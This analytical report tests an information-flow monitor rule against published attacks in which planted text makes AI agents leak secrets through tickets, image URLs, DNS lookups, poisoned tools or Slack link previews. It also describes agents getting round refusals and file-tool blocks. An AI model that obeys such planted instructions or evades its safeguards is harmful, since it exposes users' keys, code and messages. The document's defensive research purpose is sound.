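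Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* explains that the company's support staff had no access to the tokens. The agent did, because it connected with a key that bypasses the database's restrictions on who can read which rows. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that data could leak this way, but says there had been no report of a customer losing data through its tool server.

Pomerium reports that the agent read the tokens with one query and wrote them to the ticket with another. In Tansive's reconstruction, a single tool, `execute_sql`, runs queries of both kinds. A monitor that labels events by the tool's name therefore has three options, all of them bad:

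| Label for every database query | Effect of the base rule |
|---|---|
| Secret read | Allows the theft, because the trace has no send |
| Send | Allows the theft, because the trace has no secret read |
| Both | Allows the first query and blocks every later one |

With the third option, the agent can't even look up table names and then read a ticket. On the inclusive reading of the rule, it can't run any query.

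So the label must depend on the tool's arguments, in this case the text of the query. Tansive built a working example, a short program that checks what each query does and which tables it accesses before the query runs. Tansive uses this to give each type of employee fixed permissions. An app developer's agent can read tickets but never the tokens, while an operations engineer's agent can read the tokens but not the customers' messages. A monitor could use the same analysis to enforce the base rule, which would let one agent do both jobs as long as it sent nothing after reading the tokens.

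However, the query doesn't show who can read the destination. A command to add a row to the message table looks the same whether customers can see that table or only staff can. Someone has to give the monitor a list of which tables outsiders can read and which they can't, and keep it up to date. The monitor could get some of this from the database's access rules, but an app may also show customers data that it reads through a more privileged account. The safe default is to treat an unlisted table as secret when the agent reads it and as public when the agent writes to it.

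With the right labels, the base rule blocks the query that writes the tokens to the ticket. Adding a row to one's own database isn't normally labelled a send, so the verdict is *stopped only by relabelling*. The block doesn't interfere with the developer's request, which was only for a list of tickets.

The monitor can't correctly label a ticket as simply secret or not secret, because the same ticket is secret from some outsiders and not from others. Tickets contain private messages, so reading one should arguably count as reading a secret. But then a support worker couldn't ask the agent to read a ticket and answer it, even though the person receiving the answer wrote the ticket. If the monitor leaves tickets unlabelled, the agent can answer them, but it can also copy one customer's messages into another customer's ticket.

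Supabase offers a read-only mode that blocks all writes to the database, whatever the agent has read. It would have stopped this theft without any labels, but it also prevents the agent from changing the database for the developer. If the developer has connected an email tool, a read-only agent can still read the tokens and email them out, whereas the base rule would block the email.

Supabase also tried wrapping query results in warnings that told the model not to follow instructions inside them. It says this and other safeguards reduced the risk but didn't remove it, and it mainly advises keeping agents away from databases that hold real customer data. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in the Model Context Protocol, suggests raising an alert when a support agent reads the token table, which no normal support task requires. Such a read is a warning sign that the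 base rule doesn't use, like the search of the whole Drive in Zenity's attack on ChatGPT.

### One statement that reads and writes

SQL, the language of these queries, can also read and write in a single statement. The following example is constructed and doesn't come from any of the published attacks:

```sql
INSERT INTO ticket_messages (ticket_id, body)
SELECT 17, token FROM private_tokens
RETURNING body;
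```

The first two lines copy every token from the private table into ticket 17. The last line returns the copied text to whoever ran the statement. If an agent runs it, the tokens enter the model's context, so the agent has read a secret. Ticket 17's customer can also read the tokens, so running the statement counts as a send too.

If the agent hasn't read any secret earlier in the session, the inclusive reading blocks the statement, but the strict reading, which is the base rule, allows it and the tokens leak.

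Without the last line, the database copies the tokens but returns only a confirmation that it added rows. The statement then counts as a send but not as a secret read, like a file-sharing tool that returns only a confirmation, so both readings of the rule allow it.

| How the tokens reach the ticket | Labels | Strict reading | Inclusive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query reads them and a second writes them | Secret read, then send | Blocks the second query | Blocks the second query |
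| One statement copies and returns them | Secret read and send together | Allows the leak | Blocks the statement |
| One statement copies them and returns a row count | Send only | Allows the leak | Allows the leak |

To stop the third version, a monitor has to use the inclusive reading and also widen the "secret read" label to cover any private data that a call reads, even if the data never reaches the model. A program like Tansive's could detect such a read before the query runs, because the query contains the private table's name. It would have more trouble with a query that calls a function stored in the database, because the function's name doesn't show which tables it reads. The monitor would have to look up the function's code or treat every unknown function as both a secret read and a send.

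Kravchenko and colleagues prove a general result about such tools. Their monitor, APPA, tracks the set of people who may read everything the agent has gathered so far. New data can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The agent may send data only to people in the set, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

The base rule is the simplest case of this scheme, with two readers, "internal" and "external". R starts with both. Reading a secret removes "external" from R, and nothing later can add it back.

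The proposition compares two ways to check a call that both reads and sends:

- Checking against the current set: R is {internal, external}. The recipient is external and belongs to R, so the monitor allows the call.
- Checking against the set that the call would produce: the call reads internal data, which would reduce R to {internal}. The recipient is no longer in R, so the monitor blocks the call.

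To prevent leaks through tools of this kind, a monitor must therefore make the second check before the call runs. The first check corresponds to the strict reading of the base rule and the second to the inclusive one. Kravchenko and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one call. A monitor that makes only the first check allows the email and detects only afterwards that the data was confidential.

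The proof is a counterexample, so it doesn't show how common such tools are, but any agent that can write its own SQL has one. The second check also depends on an accurate description of the tool. APPA defines a tool's effect on R by the result the tool is expected to return, so a tool that returned only a confirmation might pass too, unless its description also covered the data it reads and sends. The third row of the table has the same gap.

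Blocking combined calls can also prevent the agent from completing the user's task. In the benchmark task built around the email tool, the user asks the agent to share a legal document with a lawyer outside the company. The inclusive rule would always forbid this. APPA can let a person or a preset policy approve that exact call without lifting the restriction for later ones.

When Kravchenko and colleagues ran one test agent without APPA's suggested remedies for blocked calls, it completed 35% of their office tasks, compared with nearly 90% with the remedies. They designed the tasks to exercise these mechanisms, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary office work.

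### When the attacker's own ticket is the destination

Atlassian's Jira Service Management lets outsiders submit support tickets for employees to handle. In June 2025, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger of the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack on it through Atlassian's tool server. Their paper, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), describes a sequence much like the Supabase one. An outsider submits a ticket with planted text, and a support engineer has an agent process it. The agent reads internal data with the engineer's permissions and writes it into the same ticket, where the outsider can read it.

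The agent uses a ticket system's own tools, so the labels are simpler than for a database. Adding text to a customer's ticket counts as posting, which the base rule blocks after the internal read, so the verdict is *stopped*. The engineer can still get a summary of the ticket, but the agent can't answer the customer after looking up internal records.

The destination would not have looked suspicious to the engineer, because the agent was writing in the ticket the engineer had asked it to deal with. A monitor that flagged only unfamiliar recipients would have let the data through. Staff can also add internal notes to a ticket, which are hidden from the customer, so a monitor that counted every comment as a send would block harmless work.

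Waizel and colleagues suggest blocking every call that creates, adds or edits something, or at least raising an alert when one is made. A full block would stop the theft, but it would also block an answer that used no internal data, which the base rule would allow.

They also describe a hypothetical attack that the base rule wouldn't stop. Someone who has taken over a partner company's email account submits a request with planted text, which makes the agent comment on every open ticket with a malicious link. An employee later clicks the link, which installs malware on their computer. The agent writes only where staff can read, so the rule has no send to block. No private data has left at that point, but the agent has helped the attacker steal some later.

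### A message the user wanted to send

In the GitHub, Supabase and Atlassian cases, the attacker made the agent write something the user hadn't asked for. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) instead describes an attack that alters a message the user wants to send.

The agent reads and sends the user's WhatsApp messages through a trusted tool server. The attacker sends the user a message with planted text, which the agent reads when it lists the user's chats. When the user later has the agent send a message, the agent replaces the recipient's number with the attacker's and adds the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts to the message. In an earlier experiment, a second, malicious tool server supplied the instructions, and the agent leaked the user's chat history.

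Listing the chats is a secret read and sending a message is a send, so the base rule stops the leak of the contacts. But this attack takes effect only when the agent is about to send a message anyway. Whenever it works, the rule therefore also blocks the message the user wanted to send, because the agent has already read their chats. The verdict is *stopped*, with the mark *task lost*.

Approval prompts failed here for a different reason than in the GitHub case. Cursor prompted the user to confirm the message and showed the actual call. But the recipient appeared as a bare phone number, which many people wouldn't recognise as wrong, and the text seemed to say only "Hi". The stolen data was out of view far to the right, with no scrollbar to show that there was more text. Dongol finds that approving a call's exact contents closes the gap left by approving a tool, at least against an attacker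 who sees the messages but not their timing. In practice, this protects users only if they can see everything they are approving.

The base rule would also miss a smaller leak in the experiment with the malicious server. The instructions there were present from the start and told the agent to change the recipient of every message, whether or not it had read any chats. If the user dictates a private message at the beginning of a session, the agent sends it to the attacker. The rule allows this because the trace contains no secret read before the send.

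## Which coding-agent leaks hide the read or the send inside another event?

In the GitHub and Atlassian cases, the agent published private data with a call that was recognisably a post. In several other leaks from coding agents in 2025, the data left through an answer, a shell command, a sum or an ordinary email instead, and in some cases the trace doesn't show the secret being read either. With these leaks, a monitor can apply the base rule correctly and still let the data through.

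### Answers that leak when the browser displays them

GitLab hosts software projects, as GitHub does, and its assistant Duo answers questions about them. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May 2025, describes an image leak with this order of events:

1. The attacker hides planted text in the source code of a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) in a public project.
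2. The victim asks Duo an ordinary question about the file.
3. Duo reads a merge request in one of the victim's private projects.
4. Duo writes an image into its answer, with the private code in the image's address, and the victim's browser requests the image.

Duo had the same access as its user. It also followed instructions planted in comments, issue descriptions and the notes programmers attach to their changes. Legit Security stole source code in its demonstration and points out that the same method could steal a confidential issue, such as a report of an unfixed security flaw.

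A monitor could easily record the secret read. One of the planted texts that Willison quotes in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* names the tool Duo should use to read the private merge request, so the read was a separate tool call. The send was not a tool call, so the verdict at the tool-call layer is *missed*. At the response layer, the verdict is *stopped only by relabelling*, and the user loses nothing. As with SearchLeak, the monitor would have to act early because Duo displayed its answers line by line.

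Legit Security reported the leak on 12 February 2025. GitLab's patch stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point outside gitlab.com, regardless of what Duo has read. The fix is sound as long as no service at a GitLab address forwards requests to outsiders.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on the version of Copilot Chat built into GitHub's website. The attacker plants text in the description of a pull request, inside a comment that GitHub doesn't display. When another user asks about the pull request, Copilot Chat reads that user's private repositories and answers with a series of images. GitHub's content security policy blocked images from outside domains, but these images came through GitHub's own image proxy, which fetches outside images on the reader's behalf.

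The attacker had prepared the image addresses in advance, and the choice and order of the images encoded the data. Legit Security used this method to take the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project. In another test, Copilot Chat searched all of the victim's code for a cloud service key and leaked the result.

No single address in this attack contains anything private, so a filter that checks addresses one at a time would find nothing. Forbidding addresses that the model has made up wouldn't be enough either. Willison describes a restriction of this kind in Anthropic's web-fetching tool for developers, which opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. The agent can't build an address around a secret, but it can still reveal one by choosing which of the existing addresses to open. The base rule does better against CamoLeak, because it blocks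 all remote images once Copilot Chat has read a private repository.

CamoLeak gets the same verdicts as GitLab Duo, *missed* at the tool-call layer and *stopped only by relabelling* at the response layer, provided the monitor counts images from GitHub's proxy as sends. GitHub fixed the leak more bluntly on 14 August 2025, by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) dates the first reports to 8 October. GitHub had already restricted or removed images in the editor version of Copilot Chat in 2024, so it had to make much the same repair in two places that display answers.

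### A command that looks up a name

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which programmers run on their own computers. It has tools for reading and searching files, and another that runs any shell command. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains how Rehberger used the shell tool to leak an API key without the user's approval.

The leak uses the domain name system, the internet's directory. Before a program can contact a server by name, it has to look up the server's numerical address there. If no nearby directory server has the answer stored, the request goes to a server run for the domain's owner, who then sees the full name. If the agent puts a secret in the first part of the name, the lookup sends it to the owner even if the agent never opens a page.

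Claude Code normally asked the user before it ran a command, but it had a built-in list of commands that it ran without asking. Rehberger found the list in the program's source code and asked Claude which entries an attacker could abuse. Claude picked out four programs for checking network connections, all of which look up names. With planted text in a source file, the attack went as follows:

| Event | What the agent does | Label from the tool's name | Label from what the event does |
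|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the source file with the planted text | Secret read, if the project is private | Secret read, if the project is private |
| 2 | Runs a command that extracts an API key from a settings file | None | Secret read |
| 3 | Runs a network program that looks up a name containing the key | None | Send |

Claude refused when Rehberger asked for the key directly, and it refused to contact domains known for security testing. It complied once he disguised the request and used an ordinary domain.

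The rule blocks event 3 if the monitor labels commands by what they do, so the verdict at the tool-call layer is *stopped only by relabelling*. The user loses nothing, because reviewing a file doesn't require a name lookup. The response layer would *miss* the leak, because the leak doesn't involve the answer.

In his planted text, Rehberger asked for the key first and the lookup afterwards, so the table shows two commands, but a single command line can do both. If the project is public and nothing else has started the ban, the base rule allows the combined command and the inclusive reading blocks it. The base rule also allows a database statement that reads and writes at once. In a private project, event 1 has already started the ban, so both readings block the combined command.

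Labelling a command correctly is harder than labelling a database query. A query names its tables, or at least a stored function that someone can inspect. A shell command can start any program, including a script with an uninformative name that the agent wrote a minute earlier. If a programmer asks the agent to run a project's tests, the command may be two words long, but the tests may open the settings file and contact a server. The monitor would have to predict what the tests will do, and no program can do that reliably for all other programs. If it treats every unfamiliar command as both a secret read and a send, the agent can't test a private project after reading its code, and *task lost* would apply to much of ordinary programming.

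NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Rehberger had proposed taking the four programs off the list so that the user would have to approve them. He reported the problem on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic told him on 6 June that it had fixed the problem in version 1.0.4. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, dates the public listing to 16 August and gives severity scores of 7.1 and 7.5 out of 10 on two versions of the same scale.

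Commands can also hide the reading of a secret. In November 2025 Willison described a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Google's Antigravity. By default, Antigravity's file tools refuse to open files that the programmer has excluded from the project's shared history, and programmers often keep their keys in these files. The demonstration used a web page with planted instructions to collect the keys. When the file tools refused to open the file, the agent used its command tool to print it. A monitor that labelled only the file tools would have no record that the agent had read the keys.

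The agent then opened a web page with the stolen data in the address, as in ShadowLeak. The planted text also included instructions to collect snippets of the user's code. If the agent collected those with its file tools, the ban on sending would have started anyway, and it would have blocked the page visit if visits counted as sends. An attacker who wanted only the keys would not have triggered the ban.

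### An addition tool that asks for a key

An agent learns what a tool does from a description supplied by the tool server. The model reads the whole description, but the user typically sees a shortened one. In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, the attacker runs the tool server and puts the planted text there. Invariant Labs calls this tool poisoning, and tested it on the code editor Cursor with a tool that adds two numbers:

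1. The user connects the server, and the tool's description enters the model's context.
2. The user asks for a sum.
3. The agent reads a file that holds the passwords for the user's other tool servers, and then the user's private key for logging in to other computers.
4. The agent calls the addition tool with the two numbers and puts the contents of both files into an extra argument.

The user got the right sum. Cursor displayed an approval dialog before the last call, but the dialog did not show the login key, even when expanded.

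Nobody would ordinarily label addition as a send, so the base rule allows the call. The verdict is *stopped only by relabelling*. Every argument goes to whoever wrote or runs the tool server, so any call is a send, whatever the tool is supposed to do, unless the user would trust that party with the secret. The user in the demonstration could still add numbers under this rule, because a sum doesn't require reading a private file. But a programmer who had connected an outside server to look up documentation could no longer use it once the agent had opened any private code.

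(The code that Invariant Labs printed for the tool returns the sum and does nothing with the extra argument. The demonstration therefore shows the secret reaching the attacker's program. If that program runs on the user's own computer, it still needs a line that forwards the secret.)

A list of trusted servers would make the rule less strict, but a server can change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them. Invariant Labs recommends that the agent's software store a fingerprint of each approved description and refuse a tool whose description no longer matches. This protects against text planted after approval, but the tool's program runs on someone else's computer, and what it does with its arguments can change while the description stays the same.

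In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server as well as the malicious one. The malicious server's tool description contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address. When the user dictated a message for someone else, the agent sent it to the attacker without calling the malicious tool. As with the dictated WhatsApp message, the verdict at the tool-call layer is *missed*. However, the wrong recipient appeared in the call's arguments, where an attentive user or a stricter monitor could find it.

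### A mail server with a hidden recipient

The arguments were also correct in the next case. Postmark delivers email for other businesses' software. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a tool server called postmark-mcp was copying its users' email to its developer. The server was available from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions had worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that made an outside address a hidden recipient of every message. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, which was impersonating it.

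This attack works without prompt injection. The user asks the agent to send a message, the agent calls the mail tool with the right recipient and text, and the tool reports success. The trace contains only that send, so the verdict at the tool-call layer is *missed*.

A monitor that checked whether the recipient was entitled to the data would also have approved the call, because the recipient named in the call was entitled to it. At the response layer, a monitor would see only an accurate report that the agent sent the message.

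If the agent had looked up a customer's order to write the message, the rule would have blocked both the send and the hidden copy. But it would have protected the customer only by making the mail tool unusable, just as it would have blocked McKinsey's customer service agent.

Koi calls this the first malicious tool server found in real use, whereas most of the record consists of demonstrations. How much mail it stole is unknown. Koi guessed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, or about 300 organisations. At 10 to 50 emails each per day, that would be 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September and counts a little over 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those must have been of the earlier, clean versions, and one organisation can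 download the package many times, so I would treat Koi's range as an upper guess.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but the copies already installed kept leaking. The only fix is for each user to remove the package and change any password or key that was sent by email.

### Slack opens the link

Anthropic published a tool server that lets agents read and post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. Whoever runs the server can restrict it to a single private channel. Only colleagues can read the messages there, so letting an agent post without supervision seems safe.

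When a message contains a link, Slack's servers open the link to prepare a preview. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* shows how this turns an internal message into a leak. A developer has Claude Code analyse a source file that contains planted text. The agent reads an API key from the developer's settings file, puts it in a link's address, and posts the link in a private Slack channel. When Slack opens the link, the attacker's server receives the key, even if no colleague clicks.

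Posting counts as a send under ordinary labels, so the base rule blocks the message, and the verdict at the tool-call layer is *stopped*. A seemingly sensible exemption for channels closed to outsiders would let the post through, and the trace would not show what Slack did next. I argued above that comments hidden from customers in a ticket system need not count as sends, but that holds only if the ticket system doesn't open links by itself.

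Rehberger also demonstrated the leak with Claude Desktop. In this version, the user asks the agent to read a document and post a summary for the team. Text planted in the document makes the agent add a link that contains the latest message from another channel. The rule blocks both the leak and the summary, because the agent has read the document and the other channel before it tries to post. This version is therefore marked *task lost*.

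Changing two lines of the server's code turns previews off. It also makes the exemption reasonable, because a message to a private channel then stays there unless somebody clicks the link. Anthropic never made the change. Rehberger reported the problem on 27 May 2025, and two days later Anthropic archived the server. Its policy is not to fix security flaws in archived servers. Rehberger couldn't tell whether the archiving was connected to his report. The server still had more than 14,000 downloads a week.

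INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2 July 2025) attributes the outgoing requests to Slack's preview programs and scores the flaw 9.3. Rehberger had scored it 7.5. According to VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling*, every installation with the default settings is affected.

### Malware that used the agent only to search

Nx is a set of tools for building software, installed about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing key to release malicious versions of several Nx packages. The packages stayed available for four hours, according to the Nx team's account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025). Installing one ran a script that stole data from the programmer's computer.

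According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the script took GitHub and npm keys directly. It also checked whether Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q was installed as a command-line agent. If so, it started the agent with the permission prompts switched off and asked it to find files that might be valuable. The agent only had to list the files' locations. Two of the three versions of the request told it not to alter the files or reveal their contents. The script then collected the listed files itself and published them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

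The agent's trace contains only file searches and one note saved on the same computer. It shows no send and, if the agent followed the later requests, almost no reading of secrets. The base rule *misses* the theft completely at the tool-call layer, and the theft didn't involve an answer shown on a screen. Defences that treat outside text as untrusted would also have difficulty stopping it, because the script prompted the agent the way a user would.

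The attack published secrets from over 1,700 users. In a second phase, the attackers used stolen GitHub keys to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. The agents contributed little to these leaks. Wiz found that about half of the victims had one of the three agents. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and was more likely to refuse when the prompt presented the search as an authorised security test. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. The agents' searches led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz counted fewer than 100 distinct working secrets across more than 20,000 published files, compared with more than 2,000 in the whole incident.

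Restricting the agent would therefore have prevented only a small part of the damage. Schneider's original rule, "no send after reading a file", fits the case better because he wrote it for code that arrives from elsewhere. It would have blocked the script's upload if the monitor had also watched every program the script started, since the script published the files through GitHub's own command-line program. The rule would rarely get in programmers' way, because installing a package seldom requires reading their private files and then uploading something.

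To secure its publishing process, the Nx team gave up long-lived publishing keys and now requires a person to approve each release. Coding agents may still lead programmers to other malicious packages. Legit Security got both GitLab Duo and Copilot Chat to recommend one. Such a recommendation sends nothing, so the base rule permits it, and the theft happens later, when the programmer installs the package.

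### What a monitor on the network would recover

A filter at the network layer checks the requests that programs make, so it doesn't need to interpret commands or rely on tool descriptions. Suppose it runs on the programmer's computer or the company's network, the agent's software reports every secret read to it, and from then on it blocks requests to any server not on an approved list.

| Case | Tool-call layer | Response layer | Network layer |
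|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab Duo | Missed | Stopped only by relabelling | Stopped only by relabelling |
| CamoLeak | Missed | Stopped only by relabelling | Missed |
| Claude Code | Stopped only by relabelling | Missed | Stopped only by relabelling |
| Poisoned addition tool | Stopped only by relabelling | Missed | Depends on where the server runs |
| Redirected email | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| postmark-mcp | Missed | Missed | Missed |
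| Slack tool server | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| Nx malware | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The filter catches the GitLab Duo leak because the browser contacts the attacker's server directly. In the Claude Code case, the monitor no longer has to predict what a command will do, which is hard. The agent can run the project's tests after reading private code, and the filter intervenes only if they try to reach an outside server. It has to cover DNS lookups as well as connections, or the key will leave in a lookup before there is a connection to block. With the poisoned tool, the filter can stop a program on the user's computer from forwarding the secret. But if the malicious server is remote, the user has probably already approved its address by connecting it to the agent, so the filter would let the secret through.

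The other leaks pass through a service that the programmer uses every day. The computer contacts GitHub in CamoLeak and the Nx theft, Slack in the Slack leak, and the usual mail service when an email has a wrong or hidden recipient. The filter could stop these leaks only by blocking the service or by reading the encrypted contents of each request.

The filter still doesn't have its own record of what the agent has read, so it depends on reports from wherever the reading happens. Those reports are least available where the filter would be most useful. GitLab Duo reads the private merge request on GitLab's servers, so GitLab would have to notify a filter on the customer's network. In Antigravity, the agent read the keys through a command, so software that reported only file-tool calls would have missed the read. The Nx script read its files without any agent. The operating system could report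 each opened file, but programs open files constantly, and someone would have to decide which files are secret.

The filter must also distinguish the agent's requests from the programmer's. It can limit the ban to programs that the agent has started, so the programmer can still browse. That works for Claude Code but not for GitLab Duo, whose leak comes from the browser the programmer uses for everything else. Applying the ban to the whole computer would cover both, but a programmer who let the agent open one private file would then lose access to most of the web until the session ended.

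If no reads are reported, only the approved list is left, and it applies equally before and after a secret is read. Antigravity's browser had such a list, but Willison points out that by default it included a site where anyone can set up an address and see the requests sent to it. PromptArmor's attack used that site. Vulners' 2026 database entry *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* records a similar flaw in Claude Code's web-fetching tool. Until version 2.1.163, the tool opened any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, including an attacker's pages, without asking the user.

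## Do narrower versions of the rule stop the same attacks and allow more ordinary work?

Once an agent has read a secret, the base rule blocks every send for the rest of the session, even if the user named the recipient and the message contains nothing private. For example, if an assistant has to read three emails and send three replies, there are twenty possible sequences of reads and sends. The base rule permits only the one in which the assistant sends all three replies before reading any email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* considers almost the same ban, under which no tool may write anything public after any tool has read something private, and rejects it as too restrictive.

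Four narrower rules try to give some of this work back:

| Rule | What it blocks | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base rule | Every send after a secret read | G(send → ¬P secret) |
| Two-trigger rule | A send after both a secret read and an untrusted read | G(send → ¬(P secret ∧ P untrusted)) |
| Trusted-destination rule | A send after a secret read, unless its destination is on a list | G(send ∧ ¬trusted → ¬P secret) |
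| Known-address rule | A send after a secret read, unless it only opens an address that appeared earlier in the session or is already public | G(send ∧ ¬known → ¬P secret) |
| Confirmation rule | A send after a secret read, unless the user has approved that exact send | G(send ∧ ¬approved → ¬P secret) |

Here P means "at some earlier event" and ∧ means "and". An untrusted read is an event that brings in text an outsider may have written.

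Each of the four narrower rules adds a condition that must hold before the base rule forbids a send. With the same labels, they therefore permit every session that the base rule permits, and can't stop a theft that it misses. Their value depends on how much ordinary work they allow that the base rule blocks, and on which thefts they allow with it.

### A secret and a stranger's text

The two-trigger rule forbids sends only after an agent has read both a secret and untrusted text. It comes from the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against. As an automaton, the rule has four states, one for each combination of the two conditions.

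This narrower rule allows some useful work that the original blocks. A traveller can type in a hotel's email address and have the agent read the passport file and email the number there, because no outsider's text has entered the session. The rule still stops the GitHub theft at the same point as before, by blocking the pull request after the agent has read a stranger's issue and then the private repositories.

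Reading a mailbox usually meets both conditions of the two-trigger rule, because a mailbox is private and anyone can write to it. In ShadowLeak, the WhatsApp theft and the attack on the replica of McKinsey's agent, the two-trigger rule blocks exactly what the base rule blocks, including the user's own task. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) opens with an imaginary assistant in the same position, Email-Bot, which summarises new mail from various senders, looks through the existing inbox for context and sends replies.

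*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* tested a simple agent on AgentDojo's tasks with no attacks, which gives some idea of how soon untrusted text enters ordinary work. Once the agent had read any untrusted text, a monitor treated everything the agent did afterwards as untrusted and refused most of its consequential calls.

| AgentDojo tasks | Completed without the policies | Completed with them |
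|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |

Travel tasks avoided these losses because many need only tools that the policies allowed after an untrusted read, as long as no private data leaked. Unlike the two-trigger rule, the policies also cover payments and can block an action when the agent has not read a secret. Still, the losses suggest that a rule that applies only after the agent reads untrusted text would block ordinary work more often than one might hope.

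The two-trigger rule also gives up some protection. With the poisoned addition tool, the instructions arrived in the tool's description, before the agent had called any tool. Unless the monitor counts connecting a tool server as an untrusted read, the rule lets the agent pass its user's login key to the tool, even if every tool call counts as a send. The rule also permits accidental leaks, such as an agent copying private code into a public pull request without any attacker involved.

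The narrower rule still stops SearchLeak, even though the attack's instructions arrived in the user's own search field. Copilot searched the mailbox before it wrote the image, and that search counts as an untrusted read whether or not the mailbox contains planted text.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its own version on 31 October 2025. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session, according to the text quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example through human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

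The last property in Meta's rule covers more than sends, because an agent that deletes a file changes state without sending anything to an outsider. The rule also limits what an agent can do in a session, regardless of the order in which it acts, so a company can apply it when choosing the agent's tools, without needing a monitor.

Suppose a monitor enforced the Rule of Two event by event, blocking any action that would give a session all three properties. An agent writing a research report opens several web pages and then the user's mailbox. The pages are untrusted, and opening them communicates with outsiders, so the session already has two of the properties. Reading the mailbox would add the third, access to private data, so the monitor would block it. The base rule allows this session because every send comes before the secret read. The Rule of Two is therefore stricter than the base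 rule when an agent browses the web before reading secrets.

Meta's stricter rule stops a leak that the base rule stops only with a separate ban on remote images. Under Meta's rule, the agent never has both the mail and text planted on a web page in its context, so that text can't make it put the mail into the address of an image in its answer.

### Instructions that wait for the next session

In 2023, OpenAI let users save "custom instructions", which ChatGPT adds automatically to every exchange. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* demonstrates how an attacker could use them to leak data repeatedly. The saved text makes ChatGPT end each answer with an image whose address contains a short summary of the user's message and the answer, which gives the attacker a running summary of the conversation. The post compares this to adding a forwarding rule to someone's email, a technique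 for an attacker who already has some access.

Someone planted the instructions before the session began, but the private message and the image belong to the same session. The base rule would therefore stop the leak if a monitor at the response layer counted user messages as secret reads and remote images as sends. The two-trigger rule would allow the leak because the settings text looks like the user's own, so the trace has no untrusted read.

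The monitor could treat saved text as untrusted and start each session as if an untrusted read had already happened. "P untrusted" is then true at every event, and the two-trigger formula becomes:

G(send → ¬P secret)

This is the base rule again, and it blocks just as much ordinary work. A less drastic fix is to store a trust label with the saved text. Text the user typed on the settings page is trusted, while text an agent saved after reading an outsider's web page stays untrusted until someone deletes it. The same applies to any feature that lets an agent keep notes for later sessions. If the monitor doesn't track where a note came from, it will treat an attacker's text saved in one session as trusted in the next.

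### Destinations on a list

The trusted-destination rule helps most when an agent's job is to read secrets and then send them, which the base rule blocks. The replica of McKinsey's agent, for example, read customer records and emailed them to a consultant. If the list of trusted destinations includes the firm's own staff, the agent can do its whole job, and the rule still blocks the email to the attacker. Neither the two-trigger rule nor a different order of events could make that task possible.

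The rule fails when a destination on the safe list passes data on. Aim Labs, which discovered EchoLeak, found that an approved Microsoft address forwarded the request to the attacker. Slack similarly passed data on by opening a link posted in a private channel. Someone could also easily list the user's own GitHub repository by mistake because the user owns it, even though anyone can read it. A safe list has to record who can receive what the agent sends, including through services that relay it.

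Somebody also has to write the list of exempt recipients. Kekatos and colleagues tested building it automatically by exempting recipients that had already appeared in a structured field during the session, such as the sender of a past payment or a calendar contact.

| Rule tested on GPT-4o's runs | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
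| Payments to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Every export | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to unknown contacts | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The samples of harmless runs are small, with 25 in banking and 46 in office work. Across many models, the exemption cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs (11%) but only 37 of 1,376 office runs (3%). These rules fire whether or not the agent has read a secret, so the figures measure the effect of the exemption alone.

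One planted line could make the attacker look like a known recipient. The repaired monitor treats a recipient as known only if the agent's own lookup returned it. The planted line then failed every time, and the rule flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as before.

But the repair depends on AgentDojo putting the attacker's address in the text of a message. In the attack on the McKinsey replica, the attacker sent the message, so a genuine mailbox lookup would return the attacker's address as the sender, and the monitor counts senders as known contacts. The WhatsApp attacker had also written to the victim first. Kekatos and colleagues propose accepting only contacts that predate the session, but they can't test this with their recordings. An attacker could meet that condition by sending a harmless email the day before.

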